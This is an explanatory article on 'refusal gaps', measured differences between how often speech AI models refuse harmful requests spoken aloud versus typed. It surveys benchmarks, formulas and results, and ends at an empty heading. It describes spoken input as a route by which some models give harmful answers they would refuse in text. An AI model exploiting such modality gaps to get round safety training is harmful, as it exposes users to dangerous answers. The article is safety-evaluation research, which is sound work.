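# Refusal gaps between spoken and written versions of the same harmful request

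## How speech models take in a request, and what a refusal gap is

Speech models are AI systems that answer spoken requests. Most contain a large language model that developers first trained on text, and this text model has usually had safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Some speech models refuse a harmful request less often when someone says it aloud than when someone types the same words, but others show no such difference. The benchmark *RedVox* (2026) reports more harmful answers to speech than to text, while Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in the benchmark *VoxSafeBench*, found refusals about equally frequent in both. To interpret such results, readers need to know how the model takes in a request and which two numbers the paper subtracted.

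### Three routes for one request

Take a request for help with financial fraud that lasts eight seconds when read aloud. Its exact wording does not matter.

When a user types a request, a tokenizer splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a lookup table turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The language model takes in the sequence of vectors and computes a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

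In a cascade, a speech recognizer transcribes what the user says, and a text language model receives the transcript as if someone had typed it. Amazon Alexa, Apple Siri and ChatGPT's early voice mode worked this way, according to *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025). Transcription removes intonation, pauses and background sounds, and any recognition errors are passed on to the language model. If the recognizer gets the wording of a harmful request right, the model is therefore as likely to refuse it as if the user had typed it.

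An end-to-end speech model processes a recording without first transcribing it. The recording is a waveform, a very long series of amplitude values. A feature extractor condenses it, typically into a spectrogram, which lists how much energy each frequency band holds in each short slice of time. The audio encoder, often taken from a speech recognizer such as OpenAI's Whisper, turns the spectrogram into a shorter sequence of vectors or tokens. Developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately, so a connector has to convert the encoder's output into a form the language model can take as input. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, describe several connector designs. The simplest is a single linear layer. Others merge neighboring frames to shorten the sequence, and one, the Q-Former, uses a set of learned queries to extract a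 fixed number of vectors from a recording of any length.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, write this route compactly. With $w$ for the waveform, $\phi$ for the feature extractor and $f_a$ for the encoder and connector together, the audio part of the input is

$$A = f_a(\phi(w)),$$

and the language model generates its answer $y$ with probability $p(y \mid T, A)$, where $T$ stands for the vectors of any typed text. The vectors in $A$ and $T$ have the same length and enter the language model side by side. From there on the model produces its answer token by token, just as it does for a typed request.

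The spoken request is still a much longer input than the written one. In the data from *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025), a text token corresponds to about 320 milliseconds of speech, so the eight-second request comes to roughly 25 text tokens. Qwen3-Omni's encoder runs at 12.5 frames per second, according to *OmniACBench* (2026), so it would turn the same request into 100 vectors.

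Some systems combine the routes. DeSTA2.5, for example, gives its language model both encoded audio and a speech recognizer's transcript. Foo and Lee (2026) examined it and four other models in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*.

### Continuous features and discrete tokens

Developers can pass on the encoder's output as continuous features or discrete tokens. Continuous features are the vectors themselves, whose components can take any value. To get discrete tokens, the system replaces each vector with the number of the closest vector in a codebook, a finite, learned list. This turns the sound into a string of symbols, much like text. Phonetic tokens roughly follow units of pronunciation and drop much of what identifies the speaker, while codec tokens come from audio compression and keep more acoustic detail. SpeechGPT added phonetic tokens to the vocabulary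 of the text model LLaMA. Models that attach an encoder to a finished text model mostly use continuous features, and a few take both. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), for example, describes a model with a separate input stream for each.

In *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025), continuous features did better than discrete tokens on most speech understanding tasks, but not on phoneme recognition. It is much less clear whether the choice affects refusals. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* that safety depends on how a model represents sound, but both models they tested, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, use continuous features, so their experiment cannot compare the two forms. With either form, the language model receives vectors that did not occur in its text-only safety training. For example,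 the embeddings of new audio tokens are learned only during audio training.

### Why refusals might carry over to speech, and why they might not

Developers build a speech model on a text language model, called its text backbone. MiniCPM-o 4.5 uses Qwen3-8B, and Ultravox uses Llama-3.1-8B. Most backbones have already learned to refuse harmful requests. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) name the two usual training methods in *SARSteer*. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of safe behavior, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Both methods change the model's weights so that the opening words of a refusal become the most probable continuation of a harmful request. The effect is often visible in the first token. In the Qwen2.5-Omni outputs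 that Foo and Lee collected, all 300 refusals opened with "I'm", and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I".

Since these refusals sit in the language model's weights, attaching an encoder does not remove them. If the connector does its job well, the spoken fraud request produces internal states close to those of the typed one, and similar states should lead to similar answers. Chen and colleagues turn this intuition into a bound. Let $P_{\text{text}}$ and $P_{\text{speech}}$ be the distributions of internal representations, in the middle-to-late layers, that typed and spoken versions of the same requests produce. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, satisfies

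$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{speech}} \,\|\, P_{\text{text}}) < \delta,$$

then the probability of any given kind of output differs between speech and text by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Let that kind of output be refusals, and the theorem limits the difference in refusal rates. A divergence below 0.02 would cap it at ten percentage points. Once $\delta$ reaches 2 the cap is 100 points and excludes nothing. The theorem does not establish that any particular model has a small divergence; one has to measure that.

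Some practical evidence supports the optimistic view. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) that refusals learned in text transferred well to audio. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a guard model, a classifier that flags harmful content, which did almost as well on a type of input left out of its training as on the types included (average F1 scores of 79.4 and 81.8). This is evidence that a notion of harm can generalize across media. But an assistant has to decline harmful requests as well as recognize them, which a guard model does not.

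The main reason to doubt that refusals carry over from text to speech is that safety training covers a limited range of inputs. *Jailbroken* (2023) introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model can handle an input because of its broad pretraining, but its safety training included nothing similar. Speech is a closely similar case, except that the model learns to handle it during later audio training. A model could learn to follow spoken requests without learning to refuse harmful ones.

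Speech vectors may also differ from text vectors even when they carry the same words. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) collects explanations from earlier studies: speech sequences are longer, each vector carries less meaning, and speech vectors point in similar directions to text vectors but differ in magnitude. The difference in magnitude could affect refusals if they depend on the strength of some internal signal, though none of these explanations was about refusals. Finally, developers often train the language model itself on audio data, which may change its refusals of typed as well as spoken requests.

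### The refusal gap and the comparisons around it

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Write $r_M(\text{text})$ for the refusal rate of an end-to-end model $M$ on a set of written requests, and $r_M(\text{speech})$ for its refusal rate on the same requests spoken. The refusal gap is

$$\text{gap}(M) = r_M(\text{text}) - r_M(\text{speech}).$$

The refusal gap is positive when the model refuses spoken requests less often than written ones, zero when it refuses both equally often, and negative when it refuses spoken requests more often. The comparison uses the same model weights and changes only the form of the request.

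Papers often report something else under a similar name. One common comparison gives typed requests to both the audio model and its text backbone $B$. No speech is involved, so the difference $r_B(\text{text}) - r_M(\text{text})$ measures what audio training cost the model in text. Other papers put the backbone on text against the audio model on speech, which changes the weights and the medium at once. That larger distance splits exactly into two parts:

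$$r_B(\text{text}) - r_M(\text{speech}) = [\,r_B(\text{text}) - r_M(\text{text})\,] + [\,r_M(\text{text}) - r_M(\text{speech})\,].$$

The first bracket is how much audio training reduces refusals in text, and the second is the refusal gap. The equation holds for any numbers, because it only subtracts $r_M(\text{text})$ and adds it back. Either bracket can be negative. If audio training made a model stricter in text, the total would understate the refusal gap.

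An early paper, *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), reports an average "safety drop" of 45.15% for Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio. The figure measures harmful answers instead of refusals, and compares the audio models given speech with the backbone given text. It therefore combines the effect of speech with any safety the models had already lost on text through audio training.

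The split also depends on using the right backbone. Yang and colleagues used Qwen-7B-Chat for both models, while *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) lists Qwen2-7B as the backbone of Qwen2-Audio. With the wrong backbone, the first bracket includes differences between two text models that have nothing to do with audio. The refusal gap doesn't involve the backbone, so this error doesn't affect it.

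Cuervo and colleagues made a similar split for language understanding. They call the loss in text "forgetting" and the disagreement between text and speech "cross-modal misalignment". They measured both as divergences between probability distributions over the next token, which do not add up to a total the way refusal rates do. In their experiments, misalignment explained about 56% of the variation in speech performance that forgetting left unexplained, while forgetting explained only about 5% of the variation that misalignment left unexplained. These figures come from benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, so refusals may not follow the same proportions.

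A further comparison sets the end-to-end model against a cascade $C$, with speech going into both. Billa argues that such a test needs a matched backbone, meaning the same text language model in both systems; otherwise it mixes differences in how they process audio with differences between two language models. With a matched backbone, the cascade's refusal rate is simply the backbone's refusal rate on transcripts, so

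$$r_C(\text{speech}) - r_M(\text{speech}) = [\,r_B(\text{text}) - r_M(\text{speech})\,] - [\,r_B(\text{text}) - r_B(\text{transcript})\,].$$

This comparison again measures the total difference in refusals, minus any refusals the cascade loses to transcription errors. A cascade can refuse more than its end-to-end counterpart even when the counterpart has no refusal gap, because audio training may have made the counterpart less likely to refuse both spoken and written requests.

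### Refusals and harmful answers are separate counts

Many papers report the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The remaining requests are not all refused, because a model can also give a harmless answer without refusing. Aloufi and colleagues sorted answers to spoken harmful requests into refusals, harmless non-refusals, risky answers with warnings, and plainly harmful answers, and counted the last two as unsafe. They excluded requests that the model had not understood. On average, Phi-4-Multimodal refused 49.97% of requests, gave harmless non-refusals to 39.58% and answered 9.91% unsafely. Subtracting the unsafe share from 100% would give a refusal rate of about 90%, when the actual rate was about 50%.

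Misunderstood requests widen the difference. Yang and colleagues found that the SALMONN models produced many irrelevant answers, which lowered their harmful-answer rates without any refusal taking place. Such an answer is accidentally safe: it does no harm only because the model missed what the user wanted. If $h$ is the harmful-answer rate and $o$ the share of all other non-refusals, then $r + h + o = 1$ for each medium, and

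$$r(\text{text}) - r(\text{speech}) = [\,h(\text{speech}) - h(\text{text})\,] + [\,o(\text{speech}) - o(\text{text})\,].$$

When a model refuses a written request but not its spoken version, its answer to the spoken version may or may not be harmful. For SALMONN-7B, *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports that switching from text to speech raised non-refusals by 67.14% but unsafe answers by only 4.47%. If those figures are percentage points, nearly all of the lost refusals were replaced by responses that weren't harmful.

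Papers differ in what they count as a refusal. Wang and colleagues include answers that redirect the user to safe help, which Aloufi and colleagues could classify as harmless non-refusals. Lin and colleagues detect refusals by matching phrases but use a language model to judge whether answers are harmful, so the two methods may classify the same answer inconsistently.

### Candidate causes

A gap between refusal rates for spoken and written requests does not show which stage of processing causes it. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in wearable devices, found that most models showed better safety understanding when the query came as text than as synthesized speech. It suggests that lost information or mismatched representations may explain the difference, but leaves the cause to further work.

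A refusal gap may arise because the encoder and connector produce representations that make the request unclear or differ too much from those of text. The representations may also contain everything needed for a refusal, but the language model may fail to use it. A lack of spoken examples in safety training could cause that failure, and audio training on harmless material could make it worse. Part of a measured gap may come from the test itself, since a synthetic voice, an extra typed instruction or the way a judge classifies a garbled answer can change the refusal rate in one medium without changing it in the other.

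## How large the gap is in the models tested

In published tests, the difference between spoken and written requests ranges from below zero to almost 50 percentage points. Most of these tests count harmful answers instead of refusals, so they only approximate the refusal gap. The largest differences come from a few open models, and the same model can show a wide gap in one test and almost none in another.

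### An early test, split into its two parts

The 2024 test by Yang and colleagues is old by now, but it supplies every number the two-part formula needs. They took 350 questions in seven categories of harm from FigStep, another group's dataset for testing vision models, and turned them into speech with Google's text-to-speech system. Each model answered every question five times with random sampling, and the classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled each answer as harmful or not. Yang and colleagues ran the whole experiment three times and averaged the results.

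The models received each question in three forms. The first was the typed question alone. The second added a short typed text that presented the question as the content of an audio clip and asked for detailed steps. The third gave the question as audio, with the same typed request for detailed steps. Only the second and third forms match in wording, so the difference between them is the closest measure of the effect of speech alone.

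With harmful-answer rates $h$ in place of refusal rates, the signs in the formula turn round:

$$h_M(\text{speech}) - h_B(\text{text}) = [\,h_M(\text{text}) - h_B(\text{text})\,] + [\,h_M(\text{speech}) - h_M(\text{text})\,].$$

The first bracket is again the part that audio training adds in text, and the second the part that speech adds. In the matched wording, the backbone Qwen-7B-Chat gave harmful answers in 7.09% of attempts. Qwen-Audio gave them in 19.49% of attempts on text and 56.65% on speech, so

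$$49.56 = 12.40 + 37.16.$$

For Qwen2-Audio the rates were 10.93% on text and 28.11% on speech:

$$21.02 = 3.84 + 17.18.$$

Three quarters of the rise in Qwen-Audio, and about four fifths in Qwen2-Audio, therefore appeared only with speech. Qwen-Audio's gap was 37 points when the spoken and typed requests had the same wording. It would have looked like 49 points if speech had been compared with the plain typed question, to which the model gave harmful answers in only 7.47% of attempts.

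The same split applies to the average "safety drop" of 45.15% that Yang and colleagues reported for the two models. That figure matches their per-question rates, which count a question if any of its five attempts produces a harmful answer. The backbone's rate was 21.81%. Qwen-Audio's rate rose from 44.00% on text to 77.24% on speech, and Qwen2-Audio's rose from 28.48% to 56.67%. On average, about 14.4 points of the drop appeared with text input, and speech added the other 30.7.

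It is less clear how many of these points come from fewer refusals. Qwen2-Audio's safe answers to speech mostly opened with an explicit refusal such as "I'm sorry". Qwen-Audio's safe answers opened much like its harmful ones, which suggests that many of them misunderstood the request rather than refusing it. If such answers were more common with speech than with text, Qwen-Audio's refusal gap was larger than 37 points.

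The other three models in the test are weak evidence on whether refusals carry over from text to speech. SALMONN-7B went from 50.46% on text to 52.06% on speech, and SALMONN-13B from 62.57% to 68.76%, but their Vicuna backbones had no safety training and so had few refusals to lose. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed below 0.5% in every form. Possible reasons, according to Yang and colleagues, are that Google trained it on several media from the start and that a separate safety filter screens what goes through its interface. If the filter explains the low rate, the result reflects Google's product more than the model.

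### Twelve models and a misleading average

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, tested a wider range of models. Most of their benchmark concerns jailbreaks, but its baseline is 246 plain requests, averaging about twelve words, which they also converted to speech with Google's system. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (safest) to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as harmful. Across twelve models, the average harmful-answer rate was 17.0% for text and 21.5% for speech.

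Hardly any of the twelve models is close to that average. LLaMA-Omni's rate was 9.6% on text and 58.9% on speech, and VITA-1.0's was 12.6% on text and 41.5% on speech. Without these two, the average rate would be about 2.5 points lower for speech than for text. The median difference across all twelve models is 1.8 points.

Eight models had differences between 0.4 and 3.2 points. With 246 requests, each request counts for 0.4 points, so Qwen2-Audio's difference is one request and Freeze-Omni's, the largest of these, is eight. These results are nearly as consistent with no gap as with a small one.

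SpeechGPT and Spirit LM showed the opposite gap, giving harmful answers less often to speech than to text. SpeechGPT's harmful-answer rate fell from 29.8% on text to 20.7% on speech, and Spirit LM's fell from 56.1% to 27.2%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor performance on audio in general. The lower rates on speech are therefore probably due to answers that were safe by accident, and are not evidence that either model refuses spoken requests more often.

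The size of the gap depends on both the model and the test. It shrank from 29 points in VITA-1.0 to 2 in VITA-1.5. Both versions had a rate of 12.6% on text, but VITA-1.5 had a rate of only 14.6% on speech. Qwen2-Audio showed a gap of 17 points in the test by Yang and colleagues but 0.4 points here. The two tests used different questions, judges and sampling, and Yang and colleagues had added a typed request for detailed steps.

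Peng and colleagues also argue that discrete audio tokens preserve safety training better than continuous features. They cite GLM-4-Voice, which uses discrete tokens and went from 18.7% on text to 19.5% on speech. Their data support this only weakly. Elsewhere in the paper they report 26.4% for the model on speech, which would make its gap 7.7 points instead of 0.8. Qwen2-Audio uses continuous features and has a gap smaller than either figure. The gaps for the seven models known to use continuous features range from 0.4 to 49.3 points, so something other than the form of the input must account for most of the variation.

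### Two benchmarks from 2026

In VoxSafeBench, Wang and colleagues counted refusals directly. Their set of openly harmful requests has 8,708 items in English and Chinese, covering twenty kinds of harm. Each item exists as text, clean synthetic speech and "diverse" synthetic speech, which varies the speaker's accent, age and emotion and sometimes adds background sound. They concluded that refusal carries over to speech "with little loss".

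In English, the five open variants (Kimi-Audio, plus MiMo-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, each with and without its reasoning mode) refused between 93.3% and 99.4% of written requests and between 94.3% and 98.5% of clean spoken ones. None had a refusal gap above 0.9 points. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap in the results, 4.4 points, refusing 84.7% of requests in diverse Chinese speech and 89.1% in text.

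Gemini 3 Pro refused spoken requests more often than written ones. In English, it refused 82.5% of requests in text and 92.1% in clean speech, a refusal gap of −9.6 points. The English text rate is the outlier, since in Chinese the model refused 90.5% of written requests and 93.5% of spoken ones. Wang and colleagues write that speech raises the refusal rate of the Gemini models, but for Gemini 3 Flash this holds only in English. GPT-4o-Audio refused 97.0% of English requests in clean speech, but its gap can't be calculated because it did not support text-only input in this test.

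When refusal rates are this high, a small gap in percentage points can be a large relative increase in failures. Kimi-Audio failed to refuse 0.6% of English requests in text and 1.5% in clean speech, a difference of 0.9 points but two and a half times as many unrefused requests. The ratio may be more useful to someone running a service with millions of users.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether each item was unsafe. Kimi-Audio labeled 77.4% of the English items unsafe in text and 58.5% in clean speech. MiMo-Audio, without its reasoning mode, labeled 12.3% unsafe in text and 81.0% in clean speech. Neither model's refusal rate differed by more than one percentage point between text and clean speech. A model's ability to label a request as harmful therefore poorly predicts whether it will refuse, and the weaker safety understanding of speech that *Safety for Whom?* reported can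 occur without a refusal gap.

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, reported a more worrying result with RedVox. For this dataset, 52 volunteer researchers adapted harmful requests and stereotypes from two text datasets and recorded them in their own voices. The results are based on the released part, which has 26 voices in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. About 69% of its entries concern safety and the rest concern stereotypes.

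RedVox compares three forms of input. In the spoken form, a volunteer says the harmful part aloud and a short typed question follows, such as one asking for advice on how to do it. In the written form, everything is typed. The third form adds six seconds of silence or background noise to the typed request. GPT-5.5 sorted the answers into safe, accidentally safe, controversial (neither clearly harmful nor fully benign) and unsafe.

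GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announced on 7 May 2026, had the lowest overall share of unsafe answers among the eight models, at 1.1%. It was followed by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2.6%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (3.1%), Qwen3-Omni (3.4%) and Gemma 4 (5.4%). Qwen2-Audio (10.9%), Phi-4-Multimodal (16.1%) and Voxtral (21.9%) did much worse. These figures combine spoken requests with typed ones that came with irrelevant audio, so they are not rates for speech alone.

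The open models generally gave unsafe and controversial answers more often when irrelevant audio accompanied a written request than when the text came alone, and more often still when the request was spoken. With speech, the rate reached 10% to 44%, with Phi-4-Multimodal the highest. Adding irrelevant audio to text raised Voxtral's rate by up to 20 percentage points. Qwen3-Omni was a partial exception, since only one of the three kinds of irrelevant audio raised its rate.

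Savoldi and colleagues checked the pattern with a logistic regression on 34,192 answers from all eight models, allowing for differences between models, languages, types of harm, individual requests and speakers. The odds of an unsafe or controversial answer to text were 0.38 times the odds for speech, so the odds for speech were about 2.6 times those for text. For example, if a typed request has a 10% chance of such an answer, its odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. The odds for the spoken version are then $0.111 / 0.38 \approx 0.292$, which is a chance of $0.292 / 1.292$, or about 23%.

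That average covers very different models. In a second regression, which let the effect of the medium vary by model, the jump from text to inputs with audio was much larger for Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral than for GPT-Realtime-2, with odds ratios between 2.4 and 5.9. The other open models generally showed the same tendency more weakly. For the two Gemini models, the jump was not significantly larger than for GPT-Realtime-2 in any condition. The Gemini models may still have a gap, because GPT-Realtime-2, the baseline for these comparisons, may have one itself.

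The choice of model affected the answers far more than whether the request was spoken or written. Voxtral's odds of giving an unsafe or controversial answer were about 29 times those of GPT-Realtime-2. A developer using Voxtral in a voice product would prevent more of these answers by switching to GPT-Realtime-2 than by asking users to type.

The rise in odds from text to speech also varied by language. It was 1.7 times as large in German as in English, 1.8 times as large in Italian and 1.9 times as large in Spanish. The estimate for French, 1.3, was not statistically significant. Most of the literature relies on tests in English alone, so it may understate the gap for speakers of other languages.

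RedVox does not measure the refusal gap. Savoldi and colleagues recorded refusals at first but left them out of their main results, because the best answer to a stereotype is often a counterargument rather than a refusal. Answers that were safe only because the model misunderstood also complicate the results. They made up 9.9% of the total for GPT-Realtime-2, the safest model in the benchmark.

RedVox and VoxSafeBench contradict each other less than their summaries suggest, because Qwen3-Omni is the only model in both. VoxSafeBench does not include Phi-4-Multimodal or Voxtral, the models with the steepest rise in RedVox. Differences in test design may also explain some of the disagreement.

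### What developers publish about their own models

Developers could largely settle how big the gap is by testing each new model on the same requests in text and speech, as OpenAI did in 2024 for the *GPT-4o System Card*. OpenAI converted its existing written safety tests to speech with its text-to-speech system, Voice Engine, and used an automatic classifier to judge transcripts of the spoken answers. In the main results, 95% of answers to text and 93% of answers to speech were not unsafe. GPT-4o also avoided over-refusal at almost the same rate in both, 81% for text and 82% for speech, so its safety score for speech did not depend on refusing more harmless requests.

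An appendix to the same document has a second set of results, in which 99% of answers to text and 100% of answers to speech were not unsafe. Speech did one point better than text here, but two points worse in the other comparison. Both results are compatible with OpenAI's statement that refusals transferred well, and neither supports a more exact figure. OpenAI also ran a moderation model on transcripts of users' speech and GPT-4o's answers, and blocked some conversations on that basis. Users of the finished product therefore had a second layer of protection that did not depend on whether refusals had transferred.

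OpenAI has published more safety data for its newer voice models, but no comparison of spoken and written versions of the same request. The *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, which can listen and speak at the same time. On real users' prompts about illicit behavior, GPT-Live-1 had a safety score of 0.97, and its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, had 0.74. On synthetic spoken prompts in the same category, the scores were 0.97 and 0.63.

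These figures show a large improvement on spoken requests, but they do not reflect everyday use because OpenAI built the tests around cases that the older models handled badly. They also cannot show a refusal gap, because the system card has no scores for the same prompts in writing. GPT-Live-1 could pass complex work to OpenAI's other models during the tests, so a safe answer may have come partly from one of those models.

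Other developers seldom report results for speech and text side by side. Savoldi and colleagues surveyed the documentation of 38 speech-capable models and found that only eleven had safety evaluations with a stated language. Their list includes safety tests on both text and speech for only three models, SeaLLMs-Audio, DeSTA2.5-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. For Gemini 3 and Gemma 4, it includes tests on text and images but none on speech. Outside researchers have therefore produced nearly all the evidence on the gap.

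### Which models show a gap now

The table gives the rates for models that researchers or developers tested in both text and speech. The last column is positive when a model did worse on speech, meaning it gave more harmful answers or refused less often. The rows from Yang and colleagues use the matched wording, and those from Wang and colleagues use English requests and clean speech. RedVox is missing because Savoldi and colleagues published its comparison of text and speech as a chart and as odds ratios. Rates from different sources are not comparable because each source used its own requests and judge.

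| Model | Year of test | Text (%) | Speech (%) | Metric | Worse on speech by (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 2024 | 19.5 | 56.7 | Harmful answers | 37.2 | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2024 | 10.9 | 28.1 | Harmful answers | 17.2 | Yang and colleagues |
| SALMONN-7B | 2024 | 50.5 | 52.1 | Harmful answers | 1.6 | Yang and colleagues |
| SALMONN-13B | 2024 | 62.6 | 68.8 | Harmful answers | 6.2 | Yang and colleagues |
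| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Harmful answers | 0.3 | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, main results | 2024 | 5 | 7 | Harmful answers | 2 | *GPT-4o System Card* |
| GPT-4o, appendix | 2024 | 1 | 0 | Harmful answers | −1 | *GPT-4o System Card* |
| LLaMA-Omni | 2025 | 9.6 | 58.9 | Harmful answers | 49.3 | Peng and colleagues |
| VITA-1.0 | 2025 | 12.6 | 41.5 | Harmful answers | 28.9 | Peng and colleagues |
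| Freeze-Omni | 2025 | 9.8 | 13.0 | Harmful answers | 3.2 | Peng and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 2025 | 0.8 | 3.3 | Harmful answers | 2.5 | Peng and colleagues |
| DiVA | 2025 | 5.3 | 7.7 | Harmful answers | 2.4 | Peng and colleagues |
| VITA-1.5 | 2025 | 12.6 | 14.6 | Harmful answers | 2.0 | Peng and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 4.1 | 5.7 | Harmful answers | 1.6 | Peng and colleagues |
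| GLM-4-Voice | 2025 | 18.7 | 19.5 (elsewhere 26.4) | Harmful answers | 0.8 (or 7.7) | Peng and colleagues |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2025 | 6.9 | 7.3 | Harmful answers | 0.4 | Peng and colleagues |
| SALMONN-13B | 2025 | 38.2 | 38.6 | Harmful answers | 0.4 | Peng and colleagues |
| SpeechGPT | 2025 | 29.8 | 20.7 | Harmful answers | −9.1 | Peng and colleagues |
| Spirit LM | 2025 | 56.1 | 27.2 | Harmful answers | −28.9 | Peng and colleagues |
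| Kimi-Audio | 2026 | 99.4 | 98.5 | Refusals | 0.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | 2026 | 98.6 | 98.4 | Refusals | 0.2 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2026 | 98.0 | 98.2 | Refusals | −0.2 | Wang and colleagues |
| MiMo-Audio, reasoning | 2026 | 94.4 | 95.3 | Refusals | −0.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| MiMo-Audio | 2026 | 93.3 | 94.3 | Refusals | −1.0 | Wang and colleagues |
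| Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | 89.3 | 92.2 | Refusals | −2.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | 82.5 | 92.1 | Refusals | −9.6 | Wang and colleagues |

Qwen-Audio, LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 have the three largest gaps. They are open models from 2023 and 2024 whose developers attached an audio encoder to an existing text model. This design does not always produce a large gap: Freeze-Omni, DiVA and VITA-1.5 also combine an encoder with a text model, and they have gaps of 2 to 3.2 points.

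Among more recent models, the evidence of a gap is strongest for Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral, both open models from 2025. Kimi-Audio, MiMo-Audio and Qwen3-Omni came out the same year and refuse English speech about as often as text, so age alone does not explain the gap. Gemma 4, from 2026, probably has a smaller gap than Phi-4-Multimodal or Voxtral, though the evidence on Gemma 4 comes from RedVox alone.

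In every English comparison in the table, the closed models from OpenAI and Google either do better on speech than on text or differ by at most 2.5 points. Filters around the models may account for some of this. A company that downloads an open model gets no such filter unless it adds one, so when the model answers a spoken request that it would have refused in writing, the answer reaches the user.

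## How the test can create or hide a gap

Researchers measure a refusal gap by choosing requests, turning them into speech, giving both versions to a model, labeling the answers and comparing the counts. A choice at any of these steps can change the result by several points, which is more than the gap itself in many models tested so far.

### Added instructions and repeated attempts

Some tests add a typed instruction to the spoken request, such as the call for "detailed steps" in the test by Yang and colleagues. When the requests were given as text, adding this wording alone raised the harmful-answer rate of the backbone Qwen-7B-Chat from 2.17% to 7.09%. The call for detailed steps may not explain the whole rise, because the added text also presented the question as the content of an audio clip.

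The instruction affected responses to speech much more than responses to text. Without it, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers in 6.59% of attempts on typed questions and 10.06% on recordings, a gap of 3.5 points. Adding the instruction widened the gap to 17.2 points, so about four fifths of it depended on the instruction. The 3.5-point gap is also much closer to the 0.4 points that Peng and colleagues found for the same model.

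One possible reason is that the instruction splits the spoken request between audio and text. The typed version puts the harmful question and the call for detailed steps in a single text, while in the spoken version the typed part is harmless by itself and the model has to connect it to the harmful audio. This is only a conjecture, and Qwen2-Audio's separate mode for audio without text may differ in other ways.

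The size of the gap also depends on how attempts are counted. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers in 28.11% of attempts on spoken questions, but 56.67% of those questions got at least one harmful answer in five attempts. Counting by question instead of by attempt widened this model's gap between text and speech from 17.2 to 28.2 points, but narrowed Qwen-Audio's from 37.2 to 33.2.

Counting a question as a failure if any of five attempts gets a harmful answer can widen or narrow the gap between spoken and written requests. If the chance of a harmful answer is 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one in five attempts is 41%. At 30% per attempt it is 83%, and at 60% it is 99%. Counting by question therefore widens a gap between 10% and 30% from 20 points to 42, but narrows one between 30% and 60% from 30 points to 16. It measures how often a persistent user gets a harmful answer, rather than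 how often a user gets one by asking once.

### Misunderstood requests

Some answers are harmless only because the model misunderstood the request. These accidentally safe answers can distort a comparison between text and speech. In RedVox, Savoldi and colleagues classified 9.9% of GPT-Realtime-2's answers as accidentally safe, and the share was about twice as high in German as in English.

An invented example shows how much misunderstandings can change the result. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in each medium:

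| Outcome | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 15 |
| Misunderstandings with a harmless answer | 0 | 15 |

Refusals drop from 90% for written requests to 70% for spoken ones, a gap of 20 points, but harmful answers rise by only 5 points. If the comparison includes only requests that the model understood, the refusal rate for speech is 70 out of 85, or 82.4%, and the gap is 7.6 points.

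All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The 5 points measure the increase in harmful answers that users receive. The 20 points measure the full loss of refusals, which here comes mostly from poor comprehension. The 7.6 points estimate how much less often the model refuses a spoken request that it has understood.

That last estimate assumes that the model would have refused the 15 misunderstood requests as often as the others. With all 15 understood, the gap would have been 5 points if the model had refused them all and 20 if it had answered them all. The true effect on understood speech is therefore between 5 and 20 points, and better audio might be the only way to narrow the range.

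Aloufi and colleagues built this adjustment into their scores. A language model first judges whether each answer shows that the tested model understood the request. Only those answers count toward the comprehension-aware refusal rate:

$$\text{C-RR} = \frac{\text{refusals of understood requests}}{\text{all understood requests}}.$$

They calculate the rates of harmless non-refusals and unsafe answers in the same way. They also report relative declines in safety from text to audio of about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal. For example, a refusal rate that fell from 50% to 39% would have a relative decline of 22%, but would fall by only 11 percentage points.

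The adjustment has two weaknesses. The judge's instructions allow a refusal to count as understanding, even though a bare "I can't help with that" gives no evidence that the model understood the request. Comprehension can also differ between the media, so the adjusted rates for text and speech may cover different requests. If a model mishears mostly long or technical requests, the spoken requests that remain will be easier than the written ones. Comparing only requests understood in both media avoids the second problem.

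### How many requests a test needs

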